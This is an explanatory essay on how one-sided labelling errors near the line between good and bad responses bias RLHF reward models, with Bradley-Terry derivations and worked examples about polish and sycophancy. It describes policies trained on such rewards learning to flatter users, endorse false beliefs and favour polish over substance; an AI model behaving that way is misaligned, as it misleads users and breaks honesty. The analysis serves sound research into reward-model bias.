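# How systematic labelling errors near the line between good and bad responses bias a reward model

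## What a reward model learns from preference labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers of language models train it on judgements, made by people or by other models, about which responses are better. They then use its scores to train a second network, the policy, which is the model that users talk to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. They intended it for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Having a person judge every attempt would have taken far too much human time, so they used a learned function to judge attempts instead.

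Suppose a user asks why their bread dough hasn't risen. One answer names the two likely causes, dead yeast and a cold kitchen, in plain sentences and explains how to test the yeast in warm water. Another names the same causes under neat headings and opens with a friendly line, but leaves out the test. The system's designer wants answers that help people fix the problem, and by that standard the plain answer is slightly better. Seven out of ten judges pick the polished one, which is understandable because the answers are close. But if judges lean the same way on thousands of such pairs, the labels will repeatedly rank polish above a useful extra fact, and the reward model learns only from those labels.

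A response's true quality can differ from its learned reward. True quality is how good the response is by the standard the designer intends, regardless of the labels. Learned reward is the score the fitted reward model gives it.

### Collecting the labels

Judges can rate one response at a time, as ChatGPT users do with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described using these ratings as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update and warned that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

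More often, judges compare two responses. In the usual set-up, a language model already trained on example answers produces two outputs for the same prompt, and a person chooses between them (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*). People find this much easier than giving a single response a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

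The options on the labelling form matter most when the answers are close. Christiano's judges could mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which kept the pair out of the dataset. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset, had seven options, including "Neither response is valid", but none for two equally good answers. A judge who sees no difference must then choose based on something other than quality, often a surface feature, meaning a property such as length or polish that sways judges without adding true quality.

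Some developers take precautions against labelling errors. For *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, at least five language models judged each pair, and their scores were averaged over both orders of presentation. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a vision-language model, describes balancing responses for length before showing them to annotators, and having existing reward models rank the responses first as guidance. These rankings save labour, but an annotator who accepts one on a close pair may only be recording the older model's preference.

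Preference labels are judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, not ground truth. A labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

### Fitting the reward

The standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers response *a* to response *b* on prompt *x* to

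$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where *r* is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points gives the chance that one player beats the other.

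Training adjusts *r* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write *y*⁺ for the response that won a comparison and *y*⁻ for the one that lost. The loss to minimise is

$$L(r) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the recorded winner scores 2 points higher than the other response, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 2.13 if the recorded winner scores 2 points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

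Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss brings the model's preference probabilities as close as a Bradley-Terry model can get to those in the recorded data, even if the judges who produced the data were wrong. In the bread example, if the plain answer is truly better by 0.2 on the same scale, judges who followed the Bradley-Terry formula with no taste for polish would choose it 55% of the time. The actual judges choose the polished answer 70% of the time, so a model that fits their choices exactly gives the polished answer a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, but testing it against labels from the same judges won't expose the error, because it predicts those labels as well as any model could. Collecting more of these labels would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

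Pairwise data also show only which of two answers is better, not whether either is good enough. The preference probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward leaves them unchanged.

### Two boundaries and a margin

Labels on single responses do carry that information. A model trained on them gives each response a score *s* and sets the probability of the label "good" to σ(*s*). The loss is −log σ(*s*) for each response labelled good and −log(1 − σ(*s*)) for each one labelled bad. The acceptance boundary is *s* = 0, where "good" has probability one half. A reply to a refund question that states the rule correctly but omits the deadline might sit at this boundary, with half the judges accepting it.

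In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) define the same boundary differently, by letting annotators reject every response on offer. They treat rejection as one more option with a reward of zero, so a response with any positive reward counts as acceptable. The threshold for acceptability depends on the prompt. It is higher for a factual question that calls for precision than for a creative request where small errors do little harm.

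When judges compare two responses, the line between good and bad is the indifference boundary, the set of pairs that a judge or model rates as equally good. Wang and colleagues give an example that lies almost exactly on it. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user has in mind, and the other asks what kind of program. Across ten reward models, the chosen response scored higher by an average of 0.0027, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 50.07% probability that it is preferred.

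The margin of a pair is the quality gap between its two responses, and the margin of a single response is its distance from the acceptance boundary. The running pair has a small margin, which makes it a close comparison. Another of Wang's examples, a request for a singer's home address, has a large margin because one response refuses and the other complies. The refusal scores 9.16 higher, so the predicted preference for it is above 99.9%. If adding the missing deadline raised the refund reply's score to 1.5, its margin would be 1.5 and about 82% of judges would accept it.

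The two boundaries are distinct, because a close comparison can involve two excellent answers or two terrible ones, both far from the acceptance boundary. Each boundary has two versions, one set by the designer's standard and one learned by the reward model. Bias here means the distance between those two versions.

### Why errors gather near the boundary

The flip rate is the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the correct one, and it can vary from item to item. A judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with true quality in place of *r*, often mislabels pairs that are close in quality and rarely mislabels pairs that are far apart. If such a judge is correct 90% of the time at one quality gap, it is correct 75% of the time at half that gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives this figure for simulated preferences.

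Real judges also mislabel easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the flip rate never falls below 5%, however wide the gap. The table gives flip rates with and without this assumption.

| True quality gap | Flip rate, Bradley-Terry judge | Flip rate with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 39% |
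| 1.1 | 25% | 27% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 14% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% |

At a tie there is no correct label, so the first row gives the limit as the gap shrinks to nothing.

The same reasoning holds for single responses. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that items on either side of a boundary may look nearly identical even though their correct labels differ, which makes them hard for an expert or any other labelling process to sort. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) formalise this with a model in which the flip rate is highest where the probability of a positive label is near one half. They consider the model reasonable for human annotation because people should make more mistakes on harder items. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also reports that experts comparing research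 systems agree less when the systems are close in quality.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats the share of correct labels as depending on both the judge's ability and the difference between the responses. Greater ability has the same effect as a wider difference, so a better judge makes frequent errors over a narrower range of differences, but still makes them when the responses are close enough.

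### Random, systematic and one-sided errors

We cannot infer the direction of labelling errors from a high flip rate alone. Errors are random if, given the correct label, their probability does not depend on any other property of the response. The noisy-label survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this instance-independent noise. For example, a judge who hits the wrong key one time in fifty makes random errors. Random errors can occur at different rates on good and bad responses, which Diochnos calls class-conditional noise.

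An error is systematic if its probability depends on a property of the response or the prompt, so it recurs and a model can learn it. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples (2025)* makes the same distinction in crowd labelling, separating chance slips, which are probably easy to fix, from errors on items that people find hard to classify, which seem harder to fix. The extra errors near a boundary are systematic by this definition because their probability depends on the margin, though they may still fall evenly on both sides.

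A one-sided error is a systematic error that favours one direction. Consider 200 close comparisons between a plain and a polished answer, where the plain one is better in 100 and the polished one in the other 100. One judge flips 40 labels in each group and so chooses each style 100 times. Another judge flips 60 labels where the plain answer is better and 20 where the polished answer is better. Both have made 80 errors and would look equal in an audit that only counted mistakes, but the second judge has chosen the polished answer 140 times out of 200, the same 70% as in the bread example. Diochnos uses "one-sided" more strictly, for labels whose errors all run in a single direction, so the second judge's errors are a milder case.

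### From learned reward to policy

Once the reward model is fixed, the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers rarely let this run free. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that for each prompt the policy π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

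Here π₀ is the starting model and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

The notation with β comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A larger β means a weaker penalty and so a greater optimisation strength, which is how hard training pushes the policy towards high learned reward and away from where it started. (Wang and colleagues put a coefficient directly on the penalty, and there a larger value means the opposite.) If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

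$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

The policy weights each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the starting model produces only the two bread answers, with equal probability. The polished answer's reward is higher by 0.85, so at β = 1 the policy produces it 70% of the time, which matches the share of judges who preferred it. That rises to 93% at β = 3 and about 99% at β = 5, even though three judges in ten did not share the preference.

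Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without further training. The system draws N responses from the starting model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest learned reward. If each response is equally likely to be polished or plain, and every polished response outscores every plain one, the system returns a plain one only when all N are plain. The probability of this is 1 in 16 for N = 4 and 1 in 65,536 for N = 16. Rho and Lee note that when the reward is fitted only to comparisons, the selection may also return the least bad of several unacceptable candidates.

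Shapira and colleagues argue that either kind of optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create it, so the bias must come from the learned reward. When that reward is learned from human preferences, they trace systematic bias back to the labels. A bias confined to close calls is easy to miss because the reward model can still get the clear cases right. *BadLabel* (2023), a study of noisy labels in classification, observes that errors concentrated near a decision boundary may shift it without completely ruining the learning.

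The claim to examine is that one-sided labelling errors near the boundary between good and bad responses shift the boundary the reward model learns, so that it scores some bad responses as good. A policy trained on that reward would then learn to produce more of those bad responses.

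## Identifying the label errors that move the boundary

For example, a reward model might score 1,000 replies to refund questions, each stating a deadline that the model cannot check, so it cannot tell the replies apart. The deadline is right in 375 replies, which makes them good by the designer's standard, and wrong in the other 625, which are bad. Judges label all the good replies "good", but they also give that label to one in five of the bad ones, for a total of 375 + 125 = 500. Because half the replies are labelled "good", a model that fits the labels puts all 1,000 exactly on its acceptance boundary, although nearly two thirds of them are bad.

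Repeating this calculation for every kind of response shows which errors can move the boundary. The calculation applies to labels on single responses and assumes plenty of labels and a model flexible enough to match the share of "good" labels at every point. If the model is too simple to do this, errors in one region can distort its scores in another.

### The probability of a "good" label

Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of "good", meaning the share of responses with features *x* that are good by the designer's standard. Judges can err at different rates on good and bad responses. Write *f*_B(*x*) for the flip rate on bad responses, the share that judges call good, and *f*_G(*x*) for the flip rate on good responses, the share that judges call bad. Menon and colleagues give the probability that the recorded label is "good" as

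$$q(x) = \big(1 - f_G(x)\big)\,p(x) + f_B(x)\,\big(1 - p(x)\big).$$

The responses labelled "good" are the good ones that judges recognise plus the bad ones they let through. For the refund replies, the share labelled "good" is 1 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5.

Both rates may vary from response to response in any way, as long as they add up to less than one at every *x*. If the sum exceeded one, judges would be more likely to call a bad response good than to call a good response good. Newer work, including *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), keeps this condition.

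The learned boundary lies where *q*(*x*) = 0.5. Solving for the true probability at that point gives

$$p^* = \frac{0.5 - f_B}{1 - f_B - f_G},$$

with both rates taken at the point itself. The fitted model scores a response as good when its true probability is above *p*\*. Without errors *p*\* is 0.5, and if judges only ever err by calling bad responses good, it is lower. The formula helps only someone who knows the two rates, because an even split of labels could also come from perfect judges and responses that really are good half the time.

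### Where a 20% error rate matters

Let *x* be a single number, the quality of a response, and let the true probability of "good" be σ(*x*), the logistic function. The designer's boundary is at *x* = 0. Suppose judges call bad responses good 20% of the time when *x* is within one unit of the boundary, and otherwise make no mistakes. Then *p*\* = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and σ(*x*) = 0.375 at *x* = log(0.375/0.625) = −0.51. This point is within one unit of the boundary, so the 20% rate applies there. The learned boundary has moved from 0 to −0.51, and responses between those two points score as good even though they are more likely bad.

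The table compares this case with two others. In one, judges make the same one-sided errors only on responses more than a unit from the boundary. In the other, they mislabel good and bad responses within the band equally often.

| Quality *x* | True probability of "good" | Recorded: bad called good, within one unit | Recorded: bad called good, beyond one unit | Recorded: 20% flips both ways, within one unit |
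|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 18% | 18% | 35% | 18% |
| −0.75 | 32% | 46% | 32% | 39% |
| −0.51 | 38% | 50% | 38% | 43% |
| −0.25 | 44% | 55% | 44% | 46% |
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 74% | 68% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 82% | 85% | 82% |

One-sided errors beyond one unit nearly double the share of "good" labels at *x* = −1.5, but the share is still well under half, so the learned probabilities there are wrong but the boundary stays at 0. For a response of quality *x* below zero, the recorded share reaches one half when the one-sided error rate is (1 − *eˣ*)/2, which is 11% at *x* = −0.25, 32% at −1 and 43% at −2. Errors close to the boundary can therefore move it even at a modest rate, because the true probability there is already close to one half. Errors farther away can also move it if the rate is high enough. If judges labelled 40% of bad responses just outside the band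 as good, the fitted model would score those responses as good too.

Equal flips near the boundary pull every probability towards one half without carrying any across it. With a logistic true probability and both rates below one half, the learned boundary is at

$$x^* = \log\frac{1 - 2f_B}{1 - 2f_G},$$

which is zero whenever the rates are equal. The difference between the rates does not fix the size of the shift. Judges who let through 20% of bad responses and never reject a good one move the boundary to −0.51, whereas judges who let through 30% and reject 10% move it to −0.69. The gap is 20 percentage points in both cases, but the extra errors weaken the signal that holds the boundary in place.

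The damage from a given shift depends on how many responses fall in the affected strip. If quality follows a normal distribution centred on the boundary with a standard deviation of 1, about 20% of all responses lie between −0.51 and 0. With a standard deviation of 3, only 7% do. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* assumes that few cases lie very close to the boundary, which is plausible in its example of pneumonia diagnosis. The assumption is less safe for a reward model whose candidate responses all come from one competent language model and are often similar in quality.

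### When the correct label is certain

The 20% rate moved the boundary because the correct label was uncertain given *x*. Suppose instead that *x* fully determines whether a response is good or bad, so *p*(*x*) is always 1 or 0. For a bad response the formula then reduces to *q* = *f*_B, and the recorded share of "good" labels is the share of judges' labels that are wrong. That share passes one half only if *f*_B does, so a 20% rate is too low to move the boundary, however close the response is to it.

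If the reward model could check the deadline in the refund replies, it would separate the 625 bad replies from the 375 good ones. In the bad group, 20% of the labels would be "good", so the model would score that group as bad. The boundary would no longer move, even with the same judges making the same mistakes. Some uncertainty may remain even if a model can check every fact, because experts who apply the designer's standard carefully can still disagree about a reply that is barely acceptable.

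So one-sided errors move the boundary only if the correct label is uncertain given what the model can work out from the response, or if most judges are wrong about some recognisable kind of response. The second can happen when a surface feature is persuasive enough. For example, a confidently worded reply with an invented deadline might fool seven judges in ten, and the model would then learn to accept such replies even though their correct label was never in doubt.

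Earlier research on label errors that become more common near a boundary mostly assumed that the correct label is certain. Bylander (1997), in *Learning Probabilistically Consistent Linear Threshold Functions*, studied cases where a linear rule determines the correct label and the flip rate falls with distance from the line. Du and Cai (2015), in *Modelling Class Noise with Symmetric and Asymmetric Distributions*, made a similar assumption and checked it against real annotations. They used 100 short headlines that experts had rated from −100 (strongly negative) to 100 (strongly positive), each with ten ratings from non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. Non-experts disagreed with the expert rating about whether a headline was positive or negative most often when that rating was close to zero.

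That check supports the idea that errors gather near the boundary, but it probably exaggerates the peak. Du and Cai treated a rating of exactly zero as a third category, neutral, so when someone marked a faintly positive headline as neutral, they counted it as an error. They also don't report whether the errors favoured positive or negative ratings, which determines whether the boundary moves.

Their models do allow error rates to differ on the two sides of the boundary. In one, judges mislabel a bad item at distance *d* from the boundary with probability ½*e*^(−*d*), and a good item with probability ½*e*^(−0.3*d*). At a distance of one unit, they mislabel 18% of bad items and 37% of good items. Despite this large imbalance, a flexible model would still put the boundary in the right place, because neither rate exceeds one half and the correct labels are certain.

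In practice, the imbalance still made simple models perform worse. Du and Cai generated points in two dimensions, corrupted their labels in this lopsided way and tested the fitted models against the correct labels. Models that allowed for different error rates on the two sides generally did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression and other models that assumed symmetry. On 22 public datasets, the lopsided model described above beat logistic regression on 15 and tied on seven. The accuracy gains were all under two percentage points. They are only indirect evidence about labelling errors, because the model also had an extra parameter to fit the data.

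### Equal flips protect only one cutoff

When every label has the same probability ρ of being flipped, the guarantee is stronger than the worked example suggests. A classifier that is wrong on a share *R* of responses disagrees with the recorded labels on a share ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*R*. With 20% flips, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 23% of labels, and one that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26%. The better classifier still has fewer disagreements, which is why, as Diochnos explains, choosing the classifier with the fewest disagreements works under constant random flips.

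Menon and colleagues extend the result to flip rates that vary from response to response. Their theorem requires that, at each *x*, judges flip good and bad responses at the same rate ρ(*x*), and that this rate stays below one half. The formula for *q* then becomes

$$q(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \big(1 - 2\rho(x)\big)\big(p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

The factor 1 − 2ρ(*x*) is positive, so *q* and *p* are on the same side of one half. Judges could flip the labels on 45% of long responses and none of the short ones without moving the boundary. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018) published a peer-reviewed version of the analysis in the journal *Machine Learning*.

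Menon and colleagues call this case instance-dependent noise, but *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for flip rates that may depend on the correct label as well as the response. The broader meaning includes the one-sided errors that moved the boundary to −0.51, so a reader who applies the theorem to noise in this broader sense will draw a false conclusion.

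The theorem also guarantees less about imperfect classifiers than the constant-rate result does. Suppose the correct labels are certain and one classifier errs on 10% of responses, all in a region where judges flip 40% of labels. These errors raise its disagreement with the recorded labels by only two percentage points. Another classifier errs on 5% of responses, all where judges make no mistakes, which raises its disagreement by five points. The first classifier therefore matches the recorded labels more often, despite making twice as many errors. A flexible model avoids this problem because it doesn't have to choose between the two regions.

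The guarantee weakens further near the boundary. A classifier's excess error, measured against the correct labels, can be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times its excess error against the recorded ones, where ρ_max is the highest flip rate. The factor is 1.7 when the highest rate is 20% and 10 when it is 45%. In Du and Cai's models the flip rate reaches one half at the boundary, so no finite factor exists. The boundary is still in the right place, but labels very close to it give almost no information about where it is. Bylander's earlier *Learning Linear Threshold Functions in the Presence of Classification Noise* (1994) has a related limitation even with ordinary classification noise, because its bound on computation grows as the nearest example gets closer to the line.

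A developer may also want a cutoff other than one half. For instance, a filter might keep a response only if its probability of being good is at least 0.7. Menon and colleagues prove that the protection does not extend to such cutoffs. If judges flip 20% of labels in both directions everywhere, the learned probability is 0.2 + 0.6*p*. A learned value of 0.7 then corresponds to a true probability of 0.83, and the filter's cutoff in the worked example moves from *x* = 0.85 to *x* = 1.61, which makes the filter much stricter than its designer intended. At a cutoff of 0.9 it would reject everything, since no learned probability can exceed 0.8.

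Low cutoffs move the other way. A filter meant to discard responses with less than a 30% chance of being good would discard only those below 17%. Equal flips can therefore let bad responses through if the developer sets the cutoff below one half.

### When the ranking survives

A moved boundary need not change the order in which the reward model ranks responses. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking survives under what they call boundary-consistent noise. Besides flip rates that sum to less than one, this requires that

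- both flip rates depend on the response only through a quality score, which puts responses in the same order as the true probability of "good";
- each rate rises or stays level as quality approaches the boundary from below, and falls or stays level above it;
- the rate of bad called good, minus the rate of good called bad, never falls as quality rises.

Rearranging the formula for the recorded probability shows what each condition does:

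$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(f_B - f_G) + (1 - f_B - f_G)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

The last condition keeps the term in *f*_B − *f*_G from falling as quality rises. The final term is *p* − ½, which rises with quality, times a multiplier that is smallest at the boundary. Below the boundary, *p* − ½ is negative and the multiplier shrinks as quality rises, so the term rises towards zero. Above the boundary, *p* − ½ is positive and the multiplier grows, so the term keeps rising. A better response therefore always has a higher recorded probability. Menon and colleagues state the result for a standard ranking measure, the chance that a randomly chosen good response scores above a randomly chosen bad one. Given enough labels, a method that approaches the best possible score on this measure against the recorded labels also approaches it against the correct ones.

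Suppose judges label 20% of bad responses as good at every quality above −1, with no upper limit. This meets all the conditions. The boundary is still at −0.51, as in the worked example, but the ranking is perfect. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so it would return the same response as it would with a reward model trained on correct labels. The errors harm decisions that use the boundary itself, such as whether to show a response. Reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on the size of the differences between rewards, so the policy can change even if the ranking doesn't.

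The original example, with errors only within one unit on either side, narrowly fails the last condition. The judges' leniency stops abruptly at *x* = 1, where the recorded probability drops from 0.785 to 0.731, so responses with quality between 1 and 1.29 rank below some that are slightly worse. This does little harm because all the responses involved are on the good side. If the leniency instead faded gradually from 20% at the boundary, in proportion to *e*^(−|*x*|), the boundary would be at −0.34. The condition would still fail but the ranking would stay intact, which shows that the conditions are sufficient for an intact ranking but not necessary.

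Errors that depend on something besides quality are much more damaging. Suppose judges label 20% of bad responses as good if they are polished and none if they are plain. A plain response of quality 0.2 has a 55% chance of being good and gets a "good" label 55% of the time. A polished response of quality −0.2 has a 45% chance of being good but gets a "good" label 56% of the time. The reward model therefore ranks the polished response above the better plain one, and best-of-N selection between the two will choose the polished one. The model has learned two boundaries, one at 0 for plain responses and one at −0.51 for polished ones.

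Polish raises the learned score most for weak responses. At quality −2, it has the same effect as adding 1.13 units of real quality, compared with only 0.25 units at quality 2. Without this bias, almost every label on a bad response would be "bad", so even a small share of mistaken approvals considerably raises its odds of being labelled "good".

Errors can also damage the ranking without moving the boundary. If judges tire of long responses and flip 30% of the labels on them in each direction, a long response of quality 1 gets a "good" label 59% of the time. A short response of quality 0.6, judged without error, gets that label 65% of the time and so ranks higher, although both are still on the correct side of the boundary.

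Plotting error rates against quality alone can hide these ranking errors. If half the responses at each quality level are polished, the judges in the earlier example mark 10% of bad responses as good, on average, at every level. That flat rate meets the conditions for an intact ranking, even though a reward model fitted to these labels prefers some bad polished responses to good plain ones.

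## Calculating how errors on close comparisons spread through a pairwise reward model

When judges label responses one at a time, a habit of calling bad responses good moves the acceptance boundary. The same leniency doesn't affect comparisons, because a judge who overrates every response by half a point overrates both responses in a pair equally, leaving the difference between them unchanged.

A pairwise reward model has a matching symmetry. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, swapping the two responses changes a prediction of 70% to 30%, and two responses with equal scores always get 50%. Shapira and colleagues require every preference model in their analysis to have this symmetry. The indifference boundary is therefore always the set of pairs with equal rewards, and the model has no cutoff that labelling errors could shift.

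Labelling bias enters a pairwise reward model as weight on some property in which the two responses differ. For example, the model cannot directly learn a labeller's habit of choosing whichever response comes first, because it scores each response without its position as an input. If the order is random, the habit acts much like random error. But if polished responses usually come first, the habit gives them extra wins, and the model learns to put more weight on polish.

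### Solving for the weight on polish

Suppose the reward model has only two features to work with:

$$r = w_q \times \text{quality} + w_p \times \text{polish}.$$

The designer's standard gives quality a weight of 1 and polish a weight of 0. The dataset contains clear pairs, which differ by 2 in quality and have equal polish, and close pairs, which differ by 0.5 in quality and 1 in polish. Judges label the clear pairs as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, but their labels on the close pairs are biased towards polish.

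| Pair | Quality gap | Polish gap | Better response should win | Better response wins | Log-odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 2 |
| Close, better one less polished | 0.5 | −1 | 62% | 40% | −0.405 |
| Close, better one more polished | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 80% | 1.405 |

The log-odds of a win rate *P* are log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), which the Bradley-Terry formula sets equal to the reward difference. Each row therefore gives an equation:

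$$2w_q = 2, \qquad 0.5\,w_q - w_p = -0.405, \qquad 0.5\,w_q + w_p = 1.405.$$

The first gives a quality weight of 1, and either of the others then gives a polish weight of 0.905. (The win rate in the last row is 80.3% before rounding, which makes the three equations agree.)

The fitted model reproduces every win rate in the dataset. Adding a million clear pairs would leave the polish weight at 0.905, because pairs with equal polish carry no information about it. The errors are also hard to detect from the judges' overall accuracy. If the two kinds of close pair are equally common, the better response wins 60% of close comparisons when it should win 62%.

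Shapira and colleagues reach a similar result for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They show that only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake, can create a gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses. When the Bradley-Terry form is right, that gap equals the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins a mixed pair. Here, each close pair is mixed in polish, with one polished response and one unpolished. The polished response wins with log-odds of 0.405 when it is worse and 1.405 when it is better, for an average of 0.905.

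### How the indifference boundary turns

Each pair can be a point on a graph, with the quality gap on the horizontal axis and the polish gap on the vertical one. The designer's indifference boundary is the vertical line where the quality gap is zero. The learned boundary is the line where

$$\text{quality gap} = -0.905 \times \text{polish gap}.$$

Both lines pass through the origin, as the symmetry requires, so the labelling errors have rotated the boundary by about 42 degrees. At a polish gap of 1, the model scores the two responses equally when the quality gap is −0.905, which resembles the shifted crossing point for single responses. But this point is at +0.905 for a polish gap of −1 and at −4.53 for a polish gap of 5. The model misranks every pair between the two lines, a wedge that widens with distance from the origin.

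A response that is 4 units worse than its rival and 5 units more polished scores higher by 5 × 0.905 − 4 = 0.53, so the model predicts that it will win 63% of the time. Judges who ignored polish would choose it 2% of the time. The actual judges might choose it just as rarely, since we know only that polish sways them when quality is nearly equal. The dataset contains no such pair, but a policy in training can produce such responses.

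The number of pairs in the wedge depends on how much responses vary in polish. If the two gaps are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the model misranks 23% of pairs. If the spread in polish is half as large, the model misranks 14%.

### Random flips on the same pairs

Suppose instead that the judges do not favour polished responses, but someone flips a random 30% of their labels on close pairs. The better response then wins 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 38% = 55% of the time, whether or not it is the more polished one. These labels are less accurate than the biased ones, which favoured the better response in 60% of close pairs.

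Yet the polish weight stays at zero. With the quality weight alone, the model predicts a win rate above 55% for the better response. A small positive weight on polish would improve that prediction by lowering it where the better response is less polished. But it would worsen the prediction by raising it where the better response is more polished, and if the two kinds of close pair are equally common, the harm slightly outweighs the gain. The flips do reduce the quality weight, from 1 to about 0.93 if clear and close pairs are equally common. This makes the model slightly less confident about every pair, but the indifference boundary doesn't turn and every pair stays in the right order.

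### When clear pairs hold the polish weight down

The bias spread as widely as it did in the first example partly because the responses in each clear pair were equally polished. Suppose instead that they differ by 1 unit of polish, and that the better response is the more polished one in half of the clear pairs. Judges still choose the better response in 88% of clear pairs, whether or not it is the more polished one. No choice of the two weights can match all the win rates, so the fitted weights are a compromise between them.

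At the best fit, each pair's prediction error times its gap in a feature, summed over all pairs, is zero for every feature. With equal numbers of clear and close pairs, this condition gives a quality weight of 1.05 and a polish weight of 0.62.

| Pair | Better response wins | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, better one more polished | 88% | 94% |
| Clear, better one less polished | 88% | 82% |
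| Close, better one more polished | 80% | 76% |
| Close, better one less polished | 40% | 48% |

The response that is 4 units worse and 5 units more polished now scores 1.1 lower than its rival. To overtake, it would need a lead in polish of almost 7 units, up from about 4.4 before. If clear pairs outnumber close ones by nine to one, the weight on polish falls to 0.17 and the lead needed rises to more than 23 units.

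So clear comparisons can limit the damage, but only if the responses in them differ in the property that sways judges. A developer who matches responses on polish in the easy pairs removes the evidence that would have kept the model's weight on polish low. Even when clear comparisons do limit the damage, the model's predictions for them are off by about 6 percentage points in each direction, because it applies the bias from the close pairs to every pair.

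### What the fit converges to when its form is wrong

Shapira and colleagues show that, with unlimited labels, the fit minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the recorded win probabilities and the model's, averaged over all pairs. If the model's form is right, the divergence can reach zero on every pair, so the mix of pairs does not affect the fitted weights, as long as the pairs determine them. If the form is wrong, common pairs affect the weights more than rare ones. That is why the polish weight fell from 0.62 to 0.17 when the proportion of clear pairs rose, although the judges' opinions had not changed.

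A more flexible reward model can often avoid the compromise. If the close pairs all come from requests for advice and the clear pairs from arithmetic questions, a model that takes the prompt into account can reward polish on advice and ignore it on arithmetic. It can also treat polish differently at different levels of quality, for example by rewarding it only among good responses. The bias then stays among the responses where judges showed it, provided that the dataset also contains comparisons from the cases where polish should not count.

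However, even a flexible reward model cannot make polish count only when two responses are close, because it scores each response separately. Suppose a prompt has nine responses, each 0.5 units worse and 1 unit more polished than the one before. Judges compare neighbours and choose the more polished response 60% of the time, as in the original example. To match those labels, the score must rise by 0.405 at every step, so the last response scores 3.24 higher than the first despite being 4 units worse. Judges who compared those two directly might choose the first 98% of the time, but no single set of scores can match both that choice and the eight close ones. A model that reads both responses together could match all nine comparisons, but it would not give each response its own score.

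Such conflicts can even reverse the direction of the learned bias. Shapira and colleagues construct a prompt with four possible responses, two that agree with the user's false belief and two that correct it. Their judges' preferences run in a circle:

- the first correction beats one of the agreeing responses 64% of the time;
- that agreeing response beats the second correction 98% of the time;
- the second correction beats the first 94% of the time.

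Averaged over all mixed pairs, the log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the agreeing responses a slightly lower average reward, by 0.07. The 98% result accounts for only about a fifth of the mixed pairs, but its log-odds are large enough to make the average favour agreement. The fit gives more weight to the common comparisons, which agreement mostly loses.

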